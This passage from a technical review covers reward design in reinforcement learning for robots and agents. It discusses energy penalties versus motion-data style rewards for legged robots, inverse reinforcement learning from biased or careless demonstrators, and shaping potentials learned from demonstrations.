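If the advantage of motion data is efficiency, an engineer could try rewarding efficiency directly. Choi and colleagues' 14-term reward penalised mechanical power, but with a tiny weight. At 1.2 m/s, a 33 kg robot with a cost of transport of 0.56 uses about 220 watts, which incurs a penalty of less than 0.005 per step, while following the commanded speed earns up to 1. The style reward's 12% saving is therefore relative to a reward that barely penalises energy use.

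*LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) gives energy a much larger role and uses no motion data. Its reward for a four-legged Unitree Go2 has terms only for following commands and for mechanical power, and the power penalty grows during training. Limits on torque, joint speed and posture are separate from these terms. When the robot exceeds a limit, the algorithm scales down the reward for that step and all later steps, as if the episode might have ended there. The policy also receives a terrain map.

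| Training | Cost of transport on flat ground | Terrain level reached | Steps over the worst limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional many-term reward | 0.64 | 3.0 | 13.3% |
| Commands, energy and limits | 0.28 | 3.1 | 0.5% |
| The same without the energy penalty | 1.18 | 3.7 | 0.9% |
| The same with hand-written gait rules | 0.43 | 2.7 | 0.9% |
| The same without limits | 1.53 | 2.5 | 53.4% |

The robot learned an efficient trot without copying a dog. It used 56% less energy than with the conventional reward, a larger saving than the 21–32% from dog motion on the A1. The gait rules in the fourth row, which prescribed how long feet stay in the air and how many touch the ground, made the robot less efficient even with the energy penalty. Without that penalty, the robot bounded along using four times as much energy but reached harder terrain.

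These percentages aren't directly comparable because the robots and baselines differ, and because Kordos and colleagues count both the energy that joints add and the energy they absorb, while Escontrela and colleagues count only the energy added. Kordos and colleagues also trained on nearly the same quantity they measured. Even so, their result makes it likely that a good energy penalty would have closed much of the gap in the 2022 comparison. It doesn't settle the question, because they didn't train a style policy on the same robot.

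Engineers haven't always used strong energy penalties, partly because the weights are hard to set. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, point out that a light penalty has little effect, while a heavy one can make a humanoid unstable, and that testing a single weight takes hours or days. They give the robot an energy budget instead. During training, the algorithm raises the weight on energy when the robot is over budget and lowers it when the robot is under. The engineer still has to choose the budget, but it is a physical quantity rather than an arbitrary coefficient. On BRUCE, a child-sized humanoid, the method used about 2.3 times less energy than ordinary reinforcement learning with a shaped reward. It also constrains the robot to stay near a reference motion, so the budget may not account for all of the savings.

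An energy penalty can also go wrong in ways that a style reward would discourage. When Choi and colleagues penalised positive work under tilted gravity without rewarding a reasonable pace, some robots moved on one leg and others used more energy than before. With the pace reward included, the full programme cut the energy used in forward walking by 7–15%, with no measurable loss of speed accuracy. In the harder task of walking in any direction, it saved only about 4% by itself and about 19% with the style reward. Combining motion data with energy guidance worked best on that robot.

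### Humanoids that should look human

Besides efficiency, another reason to use motion data is that a humanoid working among people may need to move in a way they find natural, and nobody has a formula for that. *Natural Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Generative Motion Prior* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several rewards on NAVIAI, a 1.65 m tall humanoid, using about 16 minutes of recorded human walking.

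One of their baselines used the potential-based shaping from the MIT humanoid benchmark. Another, SaW, was a standing-and-walking controller with a hand-designed reward. They trained each with and without AMP. Their own method first trains a model to generate human-like motion for a commanded speed, then freezes it. It rewards the policy for keeping the robot's joint angles and the positions of its wrists, ankles and other key points close to the generated motion.

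| Method | Joint-angle distance to human motion (lower is better) | Speed-tracking score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SaW | 4.093 | 2.503 |
| SaW and AMP | 2.712 | 2.308 |
| Potential-based shaping | 3.118 | 2.590 |
| Potential-based shaping and AMP | 2.088 | 2.297 |
| Frozen motion generator | 0.931 | 2.449 |

Adding AMP to potential-based shaping brought the robot's joint angles a third closer to human motion but lowered the speed score by 11%. The frozen generator came much closer to human motion and lost only half as much speed accuracy. In a separate test, when Zhang and colleagues removed the generator from their own system, the distance from human motion rose to 2.744 while the speed score barely changed, from 2.449 to 2.479, so human-like walking need not reduce speed accuracy much.

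The distance measure strongly favours methods that train on human motion, which the purely hand-designed rewards did not use. The comparison between AMP and the generator is fairer, but still not entirely fair, because the generator also feeds its predicted pose to the policy. The policy therefore gets a plan to follow as well as a better reward.

### Why the classifier is hard to train

Zhang and colleagues blame AMP's weaker results on adversarial training. The policy and the classifier that rewards it train at the same time, and either can improve too fast for the other. If the classifier confidently labels every movement as the robot's, its output D falls to −1 everywhere, and the style reward is 0 whatever the robot does, which gives the policy no signal for improving. In the opposite failure, mode collapse, the policy copies one gait well enough to fool the classifier and doesn't learn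 the rest of the recordings. Even when the style reward works, it is a single number, so it doesn't show whether the knee or the elbow was wrong.

Choi and colleagues' results fit this account. With the style reward alone, the share of episodes in which the robot got stuck had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across three training runs. They suggest adversarial instability and the style policies' slower acceleration from rest as possible causes.

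Freezing what the robot learned from the recordings avoids adversarial training between two networks. In *Motion Priors Reimagined*, Zhang, Miki and colleagues (2025) first trained a policy to track animal motions on flat ground and froze it. They then trained a second policy to add corrections for stairs, slopes and obstacles. The resulting ANYmal robot had a lower cost of transport than one trained from scratch with a similar reward. But the researchers hadn't tuned that reward for the baseline, which moved by jumping, and they say a comparison with explicit energy penalties is still needed. Even with the first policy frozen, the second tended to rely on a single gait.

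### How much of the reward people still write

Escontrela and colleagues presented motion data as a substitute for complex rewards, but several recent humanoid systems use it alongside them. Choi and colleagues' system gives the style reward a weight of 0.1 and the 14-term hand-written reward a weight of 0.9. Besides its terms for following commands, the system with the frozen generator keeps 13 hand-written terms, such as those for torque, smoothness and time with a foot in the air. *Motion Priors Reimagined* is an exception. In an extra experiment, five terms were enough for the robot to cross varied terrain with an animal-like canter.

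*DAMP* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also combines a style reward with 14 hand-written terms, one of them for energy. The 1.2 m humanoid has no cameras or other sensors for seeing the terrain. In simulation, it reached an average difficulty level of 5.76 on stairs with the style reward and 4.74 without it, and the gap was wider on rough ground (5.89 against 4.32). Without the style reward, the robot developed a lopsided gait and the other weights took longer to tune. The comparison may favour the style reward if the researchers chose those weights with it in place. The measure itself doesn't favour motion data, because it scores success at crossing terrain rather than resemblance to a person.

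Motion data can also come from an optimiser instead of an animal or a person. In *ADP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used trajectories that an optimiser had computed from a simplified physical model, and tested how well a simulated G1 stayed upright after a hard push. The robot survived 5.5% of pushes with the task reward alone and 73.4% with AMP. Their own classifier, which scores momentum, contact forces and foot contacts instead of joint movements, raised survival to 91.4%. When they replaced it with a hand-written formula for the distance to the same reference data, survival fell to 14.1%. This is good evidence for a learned score over a simple formula, although they didn't test a fully tuned hand-designed reward.

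Their classifier also needed plenty of hand design. It takes the last eight time steps as input, and survival fell to 49% with four steps and 34% with sixteen. Leaving out the signal for whether each foot was on the ground cut survival to 31%.

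## What happens when the demonstrations are flawed, and can the policy surpass them?

Most of these style rewards are based on recordings of animals and people who move well. In other tasks, the available demonstrators may be careless, reluctant to change their habits, or still learning. A designer who applies IRL to such data needs to know which flaws the final policy will inherit.

### Why matching a demonstrator limits the policy

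Abbeel and Ng's feature matching guarantees a return close to the expert's. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that the guarantee works in both directions, so the learner does almost as well as the expert but "also almost as badly". If the return depends only on the features, a policy that matches the expert's features can't earn more than the expert.

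Suppose a driver can reach the market in 20 minutes by the old road or in 15 by a new bypass. She takes the old road on nine trips out of ten, purely out of habit. Her trips elsewhere imply a reward weight of −0.2 per minute. To match her choice here, maximum-entropy IRL must give the old road a bonus b such that b − 0.2 × 5 = log 9, so b is about 3.2. The learned reward therefore represents her habit as a preference worth 16 minutes of driving. A policy that maximises this reward takes the old road every time and averages 20 minutes, which is worse than her own average of 19.5.

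With a hand-written reward of −1 per minute, the agent learns to take the bypass, and the trip takes 15 minutes. Potential-based shaping could help it learn this sooner without changing which road is best. This reward doesn't depend on the driver's habits, so the policy is limited by the reward's accuracy rather than by her performance. If she takes the old road because she enjoys the view, the IRL algorithm correctly infers that she prefers it, and the hand-written reward is wrong because it counts only time.

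### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Now suppose the driver has no habit but is careless, and takes the bypass on only 70% of trips. Her average is 16.5 minutes. The recovered reward favours the bypass, so a policy that maximises it takes the bypass every time, averaging 15 minutes. IRL can surpass a demonstrator whose errors are random because those errors weaken her estimated preference without reversing it.

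Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied when an algorithm that assumes the wrong model of the demonstrator still finds a reward with the right optimal policies, given unlimited data. If the algorithm assumes that the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, any departure from that assumption can lead to a reward with the wrong optimal policies. It tolerates much more if it assumes the Boltzmann model, in which the demonstrator takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's optimal Q-value and β sets how consistent the demonstrator is. The algorithm then tolerates any pattern of errors, as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best action most often in every state.

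Only the careless driver meets this condition. Recording more trips helps with that driver, since a dozen trips might by chance include more old road than bypass, but with the habitual driver it only makes the estimate of the false bonus more precise.

The condition also assumes that the algorithm has the right discount factor and dynamics. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the possible error in the learned reward as a distance from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically. They proved that any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, can lead to a distance of about 0.5, at which the two rewards are nearly unrelated. An arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can lead to a distance close to 1.

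Shaping explains why a tiny error in the discount factor can matter so much. If the algorithm assumes γ = 0.9, the recovered reward may contain potential-based shaping of any size for that γ, such as a potential of 1,000 in the farmer's shed. Suppose the robot later plans with the farmer's actual discount factor, 0.89. Entering the shed adds 900, and leaving it one step later subtracts 1,000 × 0.89, or 890. Each step in the shed is therefore worth 10 points, as much as reaching the gate, so the robot stays in the shed forever.

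These are worst cases, and they allow the reward to be any function. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of them. The two are also mainly concerned with learning what a person wants rather than training a policy for the original setting.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a more reassuring result. Its algorithm chooses the environments in which to ask for demonstrations, and needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that transfers equally well. If the expert departs from the assumed model, the algorithm's guarantees still hold, but with an additional error that is proportional to the expert's suboptimality and that further demonstrations from the same expert don't remove. The guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted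 sum of known features with a limit on the weights, which rules out the potential of 1,000. They also measure the performance of the resulting policy, not the distance between rewards.

It is hard to correct for a demonstrator's biases by learning them along with her reward, because different combinations of the two can predict the same behaviour. A driver who keeps taking the old road may like it, or she may dislike it and take it out of habit. As Skalse and Abate note, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to separate a reward from a behavioural model in a single dataset. Researchers can instead build known biases into the model by hand. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews both approaches and mentions an experiment that learned the model and the reward in two steps but ran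 into significant practical difficulties.

Sometimes a demonstrator only appears to make mistakes because the record is incomplete. The driver may have heard on the radio that the bypass was blocked. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in settings such as healthcare, where a doctor may act on information that never reaches the database. The method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information may plausibly explain the apparent mistakes.

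### Telling the algorithm which features are good

To do better than a biased demonstrator, the algorithm needs information that the demonstrator's behaviour doesn't contain. In Syed and Schapire's method, this information is the sign of each feature's weight. The designer states, for example, that speed is good and collisions are bad, but not how many collisions a given gain in speed is worth.

Syed and Schapire treat learning as a game. The learner picks a policy, or a random mixture of policies, and an opponent picks the weights that make the learner look worst compared with the expert:

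v\* = max over π, min over w: w·μ(π) − w·μ_E

Here μ(π) and μ_E are the feature expectations of the learner and the expert, and the designer defines every feature so that more of it is better. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. Copying the expert gives a value of 0, so v\* is never negative. If v\* is positive, the learner beats the expert by at least v\*, whatever the true weights are.

In the field with four routes, feature matching reproduced the farmer's totals for mud and seedlings. If the designer says both are bad, the learner instead takes the long way round, which has neither. But if route length is also a feature and the farmer's route is the shortest, the opponent can put all the weight on length. Then v\* drops to 0, and the method guarantees nothing beyond the farmer's own performance.

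Syed and Schapire compared their method with Abbeel and Ng's on a simulated three-lane highway. One expert drove fast and ignored collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Expert | Policy | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Feature matching | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | Known signs | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad | Feature matching | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
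| Bad | Known signs | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Known signs | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Feature matching reproduced both experts' figures exactly. With known signs, the policy was much better than the bad expert, but its figures matched those of a policy trained without any expert. The improvement therefore came from the designer's knowledge of the signs, which amounts to a partly hand-written reward. If the designer isn't sure of a sign, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces v\* to 0, and the method goes back to imitating the expert.

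### Learning from a ranking

A person who can't name the right features may still be able to say which of two attempts was better. T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A neural network gives each state a reward r, and the model predicts that attempt j beats attempt i with probability

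exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j)),

where R_i and R_j are the total rewards of the two attempts. Totals of 1 and 3, for example, give the second attempt an 88% chance of being better. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the ranking. A reward of 0 everywhere, which can explain any single expert, predicts 50% for every pair and so fits badly. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the finished reward.

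The hope is that whatever distinguishes a mediocre attempt from a poor one also distinguishes an excellent attempt from a mediocre one. Brown and colleagues tested this on eight Atari games, using 12 demonstrations per game from agents at different stages of training. They ranked the demonstrations by true score and hid the score display from the reward network.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
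|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. These were striking results in 2019, when adversarial imitation barely worked on Atari. But the figures are the best average among three training runs, which inflates the score of every learned policy in the table, and most of the demonstrations left plenty of room for improvement. In Hero, the learned reward extrapolated badly and the agent scored nothing. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games than for winning ones. The very high Q\*bert score came from a repeatable trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations, even though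 the learned reward matched the true score poorly there.

The ranking doesn't have to be perfect. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, T-REX could tolerate errors in about 15% of the ranked pairs. Online workers who watched pairs of Atari clips agreed with the true ranking 63–88% of the time, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. It also learned useful rewards on simulated robots when Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations only by how long the demonstrating agent had been training.

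Ranking the habitual driver's trips by arrival time would put the few bypass trips first, and T-REX would learn to favour the bypass. The ranking supplies the true objective that her choices obscure. The Atari results likewise don't show an advantage over a hand-written reward, because the true ranking came from the game score, and a designer with access to the score could have trained the agent on it directly.

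### Making worse demonstrations on purpose

In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) introduced D-REX, which needs no human rankings. It first trains a behavioural clone, then runs the clone with increasing amounts of noise, replacing its action with a random one on, say, 25%, 50% or 75% of steps. It ranks the runs from least to most noisy, on the assumption that more noise means worse performance, and passes the ranked runs to T-REX.

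In tests on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, performance fell almost steadily as noise increased. The final policies beat the best demonstration in every task except Pong. On Atari, the average improvement over the best demonstration was 39%, excluding Q\*bert, where the agent found a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

Brown and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees an improvement when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The demonstrator's return must fall short of the best possible by more than

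ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖ / (1 − γ),

where ‖ε‖ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and ε_Φ is the largest difference between the trained policy's feature totals and the best policy's. With γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.005 per state already requires a shortfall of more than 1. A poor demonstrator is therefore easier to beat than a good one, and nobody can check the condition without knowing the true reward.

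D-REX's weak point is its assumption that performance falls steadily as noise is added. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns that this may not hold in more complex domains, and it doesn't hold for the habitual driver. Her clone takes the bypass on 10% of trips, while a driver who picks roads at random takes it on 50% and arrives two minutes earlier on average. D-REX would still rank the random trips as worse, so its learned reward would favor avoiding the bypass. Adding noise can reveal what a competent demonstrator was trying to do, but it can't correct a consistent bias like hers.

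### Failures and demonstrators of different skill

A failed attempt can show what to avoid if someone labels it as a failure. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, extended maximum causal entropy IRL to use both kinds of data. Each feature gets one weight from the successes, which the algorithm adjusts until the policy matches them, and a second weight from the failures:

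w_F = (policy's average − failures' average) / λ

If the current policy crosses one patch of mud per trip, the failed trips crossed three, and λ is 2, then the second weight for mud is −1, which makes mud less attractive. If the failed trips resembled the policy in some other feature, such as speed, that feature's second weight stays near zero, so the method doesn't reject everything about a failed attempt. The algorithm starts with a large λ, so the failures have little effect at first, and lowers it gradually to keep training stable. In simulations of a robot avoiding a moving obstacle, the method generalised better than ordinary IRL when successful demonstrations were scarce. It also did better on data from a real telepresence robot.

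Even a perfect expert's demonstrations leave out information that worse demonstrators can provide. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, prove that a reward can make the expert's policy optimal and still assign equal value to two other policies, one far worse than the other. If the farmer avoids both long grass and a ditch, her drives don't show that the ditch is worse. A novice who drives through the grass and ranks above one who ends up in the ditch would show it. In a 16-by-16 grid where even rows were better than odd ones, the optimal policy didn't reveal the difference, but four ranked groups of policies did. The policy learned from those groups did at least 20% better than one from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

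Castro and colleagues also applied their method to 5,000 taxi drivers in Hangzhou, whom they ranked by the share of the day spent without a passenger. This is a promising use for IRL because the designer can easily measure success over a whole day but would struggle to write a reward for each road.

### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

Ranking methods need some demonstrators to be better than others, so they can't use several people who are equally good overall but know different parts of the task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ranking with a bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best return. The algorithm keeps every reward under which each demonstrator stays within their bound. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink this set, and if the bounds are correct, the true reward remains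 in it.

A bound of five minutes would keep an arrival-time reward in the set for the habitual driver, whereas an algorithm that assumes she is optimal would exclude it. The bound doesn't prove that arrival time is what matters, so demonstrations from others have to rule out the alternatives. Kim and colleagues prove that enough varied demonstrators can do this even if none of them is close to optimal.

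The researchers tested this in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. In the harder case, each demonstrator knew only one portal. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best return under the recovered reward, so a smaller gap is better.

| Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators, each knowing one portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intersected bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

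Maximum-entropy IRL hardly improved because it fitted the average behaviour, and on average the demonstrators walked past 19 of the 20 portals. However, a reward that is the same everywhere would score a perfect 0 on this measure. Kim and colleagues reduce the risk of choosing such a reward by selecting the one in the set that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor policy. They didn't report how a policy retrained on the reward performs in the grid. The bounds may also be unknown in practice, in which case the designer has to tune them.

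### Demonstrators who are still learning

Some demonstrators improve while the algorithm is collecting their demonstrations. A new user of a film service may try comedies and documentaries before settling on thrillers, so her early choices are weak evidence of her taste. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied what an observer can infer from such a learner's actions alone.

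Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that the learner has *no regret*, meaning that her average loss per step, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. Predicting that her most recent choice is the best one then works well. When there is only one state, the total loss from following these predictions is at most 1 more than the bound on her own total loss. But they prove that no algorithm can reliably recover the size of her rewards. For example, once she watches only thrillers, her choices don't show whether she finds comedies slightly worse or unbearable.

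If she instead follows the Boltzmann model and her reward estimates become accurate, she keeps choosing every genre at a rate that depends on how much she likes it. An observer who knows how consistent she is and what the rewards add up to can then recover the reward values from these rates. Whether the observer can also predict her action probabilities well remains an open conjecture.

Both models assume that the learner eventually discovers what is good for her. The habitual driver doesn't fit the first model, because she keeps losing an average of 4.5 minutes per trip for as long as she is observed.

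## Can demonstrations supply the shaping reward?

An observer can't tell from the habitual driver's trips alone that she is wasting time. But a designer who also has a reward they trust, such as −1 per minute, can keep it as the objective and build a potential function from her trips. The reward then determines which policy is best, and the demonstrations only influence what the agent tries first.

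In the earlier example, maximum-entropy IRL fit her habit with a bonus for the old road worth 16 minutes. If the designer adds this bonus directly to the reward, the 20-minute old road scores −4 and beats the 15-minute bypass. If the designer instead uses the bonus as a potential (with γ = 1 for simplicity), the agent receives 16 points when it turns onto the old road and loses them when it arrives at the market. The old road then scores −20, so the bypass is still best. The agent may waste some early trips on the old road, but with enough training it will switch to the bypass.

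### Similarity to what the demonstrator did

Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, give an action a high potential if the demonstrator took it in a similar state. For a state s and action a, their method looks through the demonstrated states in which the demonstrator took a, finds the one closest to s, and calls it s_d. The potential is

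Φ(s, a) = exp(−‖s − s_d‖² / 2σ),

with every state variable scaled to run from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.2, an exact match has a potential of 1 and a state at a distance of 0.5 has 0.54. An action that the demonstrator never took has 0.

They first tested this on Cart Pole, using demonstrations from a nearly optimal agent that made 5% of its moves at random. With 128 demonstrated steps, the shaped agent learned much faster than an agent without demonstrations. It also beat HAT, an earlier method that trains a classifier to imitate the demonstrator and uses the classifier's choices to set the starting Q-values. With the longest demonstrations, up to 4,096 steps, HAT outperformed the shaped agent because its classifier smoothed out the random moves, while the potential steered the agent toward each one.

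In a version of Super Mario Bros, the agents received one playthrough from one of four demonstrators, whose average scores ranged from 962 to 2,619. With every demonstrator, the agents with the similarity potential learned at least as fast as the others and ended with scores at least as good. These agents used the potential only to set their starting Q-values, because adding the shaping reward made the results worse. Brys and colleagues acknowledge that the designer has to tune the method by choosing σ, the scale of the potential, and how to apply it.

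### A recovered reward as the potential

In *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Suay, Brys and colleagues (2016) used an IRL algorithm that needs no model of the dynamics to learn a reward from ten human demonstrations. They used this reward, a weighted sum of features, for shaping in two ways. The static version uses it as a fixed potential over states. The dynamic version treats it as advice and learns a changing potential from it, using the method of Harutyunyan and colleagues.

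Using a recovered reward as the shaping potential is unusual. The ideal potential counts all future rewards, while a recovered reward covers only the present step. It can still work if the recovered reward rises steadily towards the goal, as a weighted sum of map coordinates may do when the goal is in a corner. Reward ambiguity also matters less in shaping than in ordinary IRL, because the original reward still determines which policy is best.

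The first task was a maze in which the agent lost 1 point for each step and 10 for hitting a wall, and gained 10 for reaching the exit. The second was the Mario game, with 27 state variables and a new random level in every episode. The comparison included HAT, the similarity potential of Brys and colleagues, and agents without demonstrations. The results are averages over 25 runs in the maze and 10 in Mario.

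| Agent | Maze, total over 150 episodes | Maze, last episode | Mario, total over 20,000 episodes | Mario, final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | −152,000 | −223 | 20.1 million | 1,410 |
| Recovered reward, static | −94,000 | −166 | 22.3 million | 1,432 |
| Recovered reward, dynamic | −114,000 | −268 | 25.7 million | 1,399 |
| Similarity potential | −160,000 | −186 | 22.3 million | 1,268 |
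| HAT | −150,000 | −222 | 13.3 million | 867 |

The recovered reward helped the agents earn more while they were learning, but it did not lead to measurably better final policies. In Mario, the dynamic version passed the human demonstrator's average of 1,224 points after about 4,000 episodes, compared with 10,000 for the static version and 11,000 without demonstrations. By the end of training, both versions performed the same as the agent without demonstrations. In the maze, none of the differences in the last episode was statistically significant.

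In the maze, the static version had the best total but the worst first episode, scoring −7,973 against −3,730 without demonstrations. HAT scored −165 in its first episode, so a designer who cares about early mistakes, for example when training a real robot, might prefer it.

The dynamic version succeeded in Mario, but it had no valid guarantee of preserving the best policy. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that learning a potential this way can change that policy, though there is no sign of this in the final score of 1,399. Suay and colleagues also didn't test a hand-written potential, such as the distance to the maze's exit, so their results can't show whether IRL finds a better potential than a designer would.

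*Reward Shaping by Demonstration* also compared Gaussian and IRL-based potentials, on three small control and navigation tasks. The Gaussian potential could speed up learning by capturing local information, while the IRL potential could be more resilient to bad demonstrations. This fits the Cart Pole results, where the similarity potential did worse because it kept every random move. IRL summarises all the demonstrations in a few weights, so a single odd move has less influence.

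### Densities and classifiers

Measuring the distance to the nearest example works poorly when states have many dimensions. Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020), in *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, instead train a neural network on the demonstrations. In one version, the network estimates the probability density p(s, a) of the demonstrated states and actions, and the potential is proportional to log p(s, a). The other version uses a classifier that distinguishes real demonstrations from artificial ones. Style rewards come from a similar classifier but, unlike this potential, can change the best policy. This classifier is also fully trained before reinforcement learning starts, so the policy and the classifier never train against each other.

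These potentials depend on the action, so the agent must add them back to its Q-values before comparing actions. Otherwise, even a good demonstration can mislead it. Suppose the driver always takes the 15-minute bypass, and the potential is 16 for turning onto it and 0 for the old road. Shaping lowers the bypass's Q-value from −15 to −31 and leaves the old road's at −20. An agent that doesn't add back the 16 learns to avoid the bypass she demonstrated.

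Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to insert a peg into a hole or move an object to a target. The reward was −1 on every step until the task was done. An agent trained without demonstrations never found the goal, and a behavioural clone succeeded only from some starting positions. Both kinds of potential led to successful policies, although the classifier version failed in one of its five runs.

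A simplified version of the peg task used demonstrations that lifted the peg too high in a region that the best path has to cross. Both potentials still led to the best policy. The usual alternative, penalising the agent for departing from the demonstrations, found the best policy when the task reward had a weight of 0.01 relative to the penalty, but not when the weight was 0.0001.

On a real arm, the shaped agent found a good policy in about 200 episodes and then got worse. The reward favoured getting the peg into the hole quickly, so the agent straightened its path and began hitting the holder. Wu and colleagues suggest changing the reward to penalise contact.

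### A demonstration as a moving target

*D-Shape* (Wang, Warnell and Stone, 2023) needs only one demonstration, which doesn't have to include actions. At each time step, the agent's target is the state the demonstrator reached next, and the potential is minus the distance to that target. The target is part of the agent's state, so the invariance theorem applies. After each episode, the algorithm also relabels the agent's experience with the states it actually reached as the targets, so the agent can learn how to reach those states even from a failed attempt.

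The D-Shape experiments used grids with sides of 10, 20 and 30 cells, with 30 runs per method. One demonstration was optimal, and three others ended in the wrong place, up to 6 cells from the goal in the two smaller grids and 12 in the largest. D-Shape found the best route in every case. With the optimal demonstration, it learned faster than ordinary Q-learning and than a version of the similarity potential. Most of this gain came from the shaping and the rest from the relabelling.

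The most informative comparison was with an agent that received the same distance directly as a reward. With a well-chosen weight, this agent also reached the best policy from every demonstration, though more slowly than D-Shape. When the weight was too large and the demonstration was poor, it moved away from the best policy as training went on. As with the humanoid in the MIT benchmark, the potential form mattered most when the designer had chosen the weight badly.

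### Learning to run from a video

Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman (2020), in *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data*, used demonstrations to shape the reward for a simulated two-legged runner controlled by muscles. The original reward was the distance covered minus muscle strain. They marked the positions of the knees and feet by hand in a YouTube video of a person running, four times per half step. The closer the simulated runner's knees and feet were to the marked positions, the higher the potential.

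Their baseline combined techniques from the ten best entries in a 2017 competition on the same task. After 12 hours of training, the shaped agent ran twice as fast as this baseline, and it was still well ahead after 24 hours. The comparison is slightly biased toward shaping, because the researchers had first picked the best of three videos and the best of three formulas for the potential. They also ended training while both agents were still improving. In theory both would eventually reach the same speed, so the result is evidence of faster learning, not of a better final policy.

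To test poor demonstrations, Malysheva and colleagues replaced the video with a slow runner, the baseline agent after 12 hours of training. At 12 hours, the agent shaped by this runner performed about as well as the baseline, so the poor demonstrations had neither helped nor hurt much. By 20 hours, the shaped agent performed more than twice as well as the slow runner.

### Symbolic potentials from five demonstrations

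Recent robotics work uses this approach on real arms. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, introduced FLORA, which learns a potential from five demonstrations on video. It works in three steps:

1. Software tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target in three dimensions, relative to the object. The potential therefore doesn't depend on colours or the camera angle.
2. A language model writes a short program that turns these positions into a progress score.
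3. An optimiser tunes the numbers in the program so that the score rises steadily during the demonstrations. The language model then looks at the results and revises the program.

Ordinary potential-based shaping gave unstable training on these tasks. Suppose the potential is 0.9 when a peg is at the hole and 0.1 when it is on the table. If a robot carries the peg to the hole and then drops it on the table, the potential falls back to 0.1, so the robot receives almost the same total shaping reward as one that never picked up the peg. FLORA adds a second potential that depends on the highest progress so far, which a later mistake can't lower.

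The proof that this preserves the best policy covers tasks that never end. If the learner treats the end of an episode as final, the bonus for past progress stays in the episode's total reward, which is the kind of leftover term Grześ warned about. Setting the final potential to 0 would cancel it. The leftover bonus may do no harm in these tasks, since the highest levels of progress are close to success.

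Xu and colleagues trained a Franka arm with FLORA, with a sparse reward for success, and with ReWiND, a learned reward model that had also been trained on a large robot dataset. The table gives successes out of 20 attempts after 20 and 60 minutes of training.

| Task | Sparse reward | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a box | 0, then 0 | 8, then 20 | 20, then 20 |
| Insert a peg | 0, then 8 | 5, then 20 | 20, then 20 |
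| Unscrew a bulb | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 9 |

These times leave out the one to eight hours of computation needed to learn each potential, but a potential can be reused. Using the one learned for the original box, the arm trained for 30 minutes on each of five variants with a moved box, a moved camera or a new box. It succeeded in 15 to 20 of 20 attempts on each, while ReWiND succeeded in 10 on one variant and at most 2 on each of the others. The researchers didn't train a policy on a hand-written dense reward, so the results show a large gain over a sparse reward but can't establish a gain over careful hand design.

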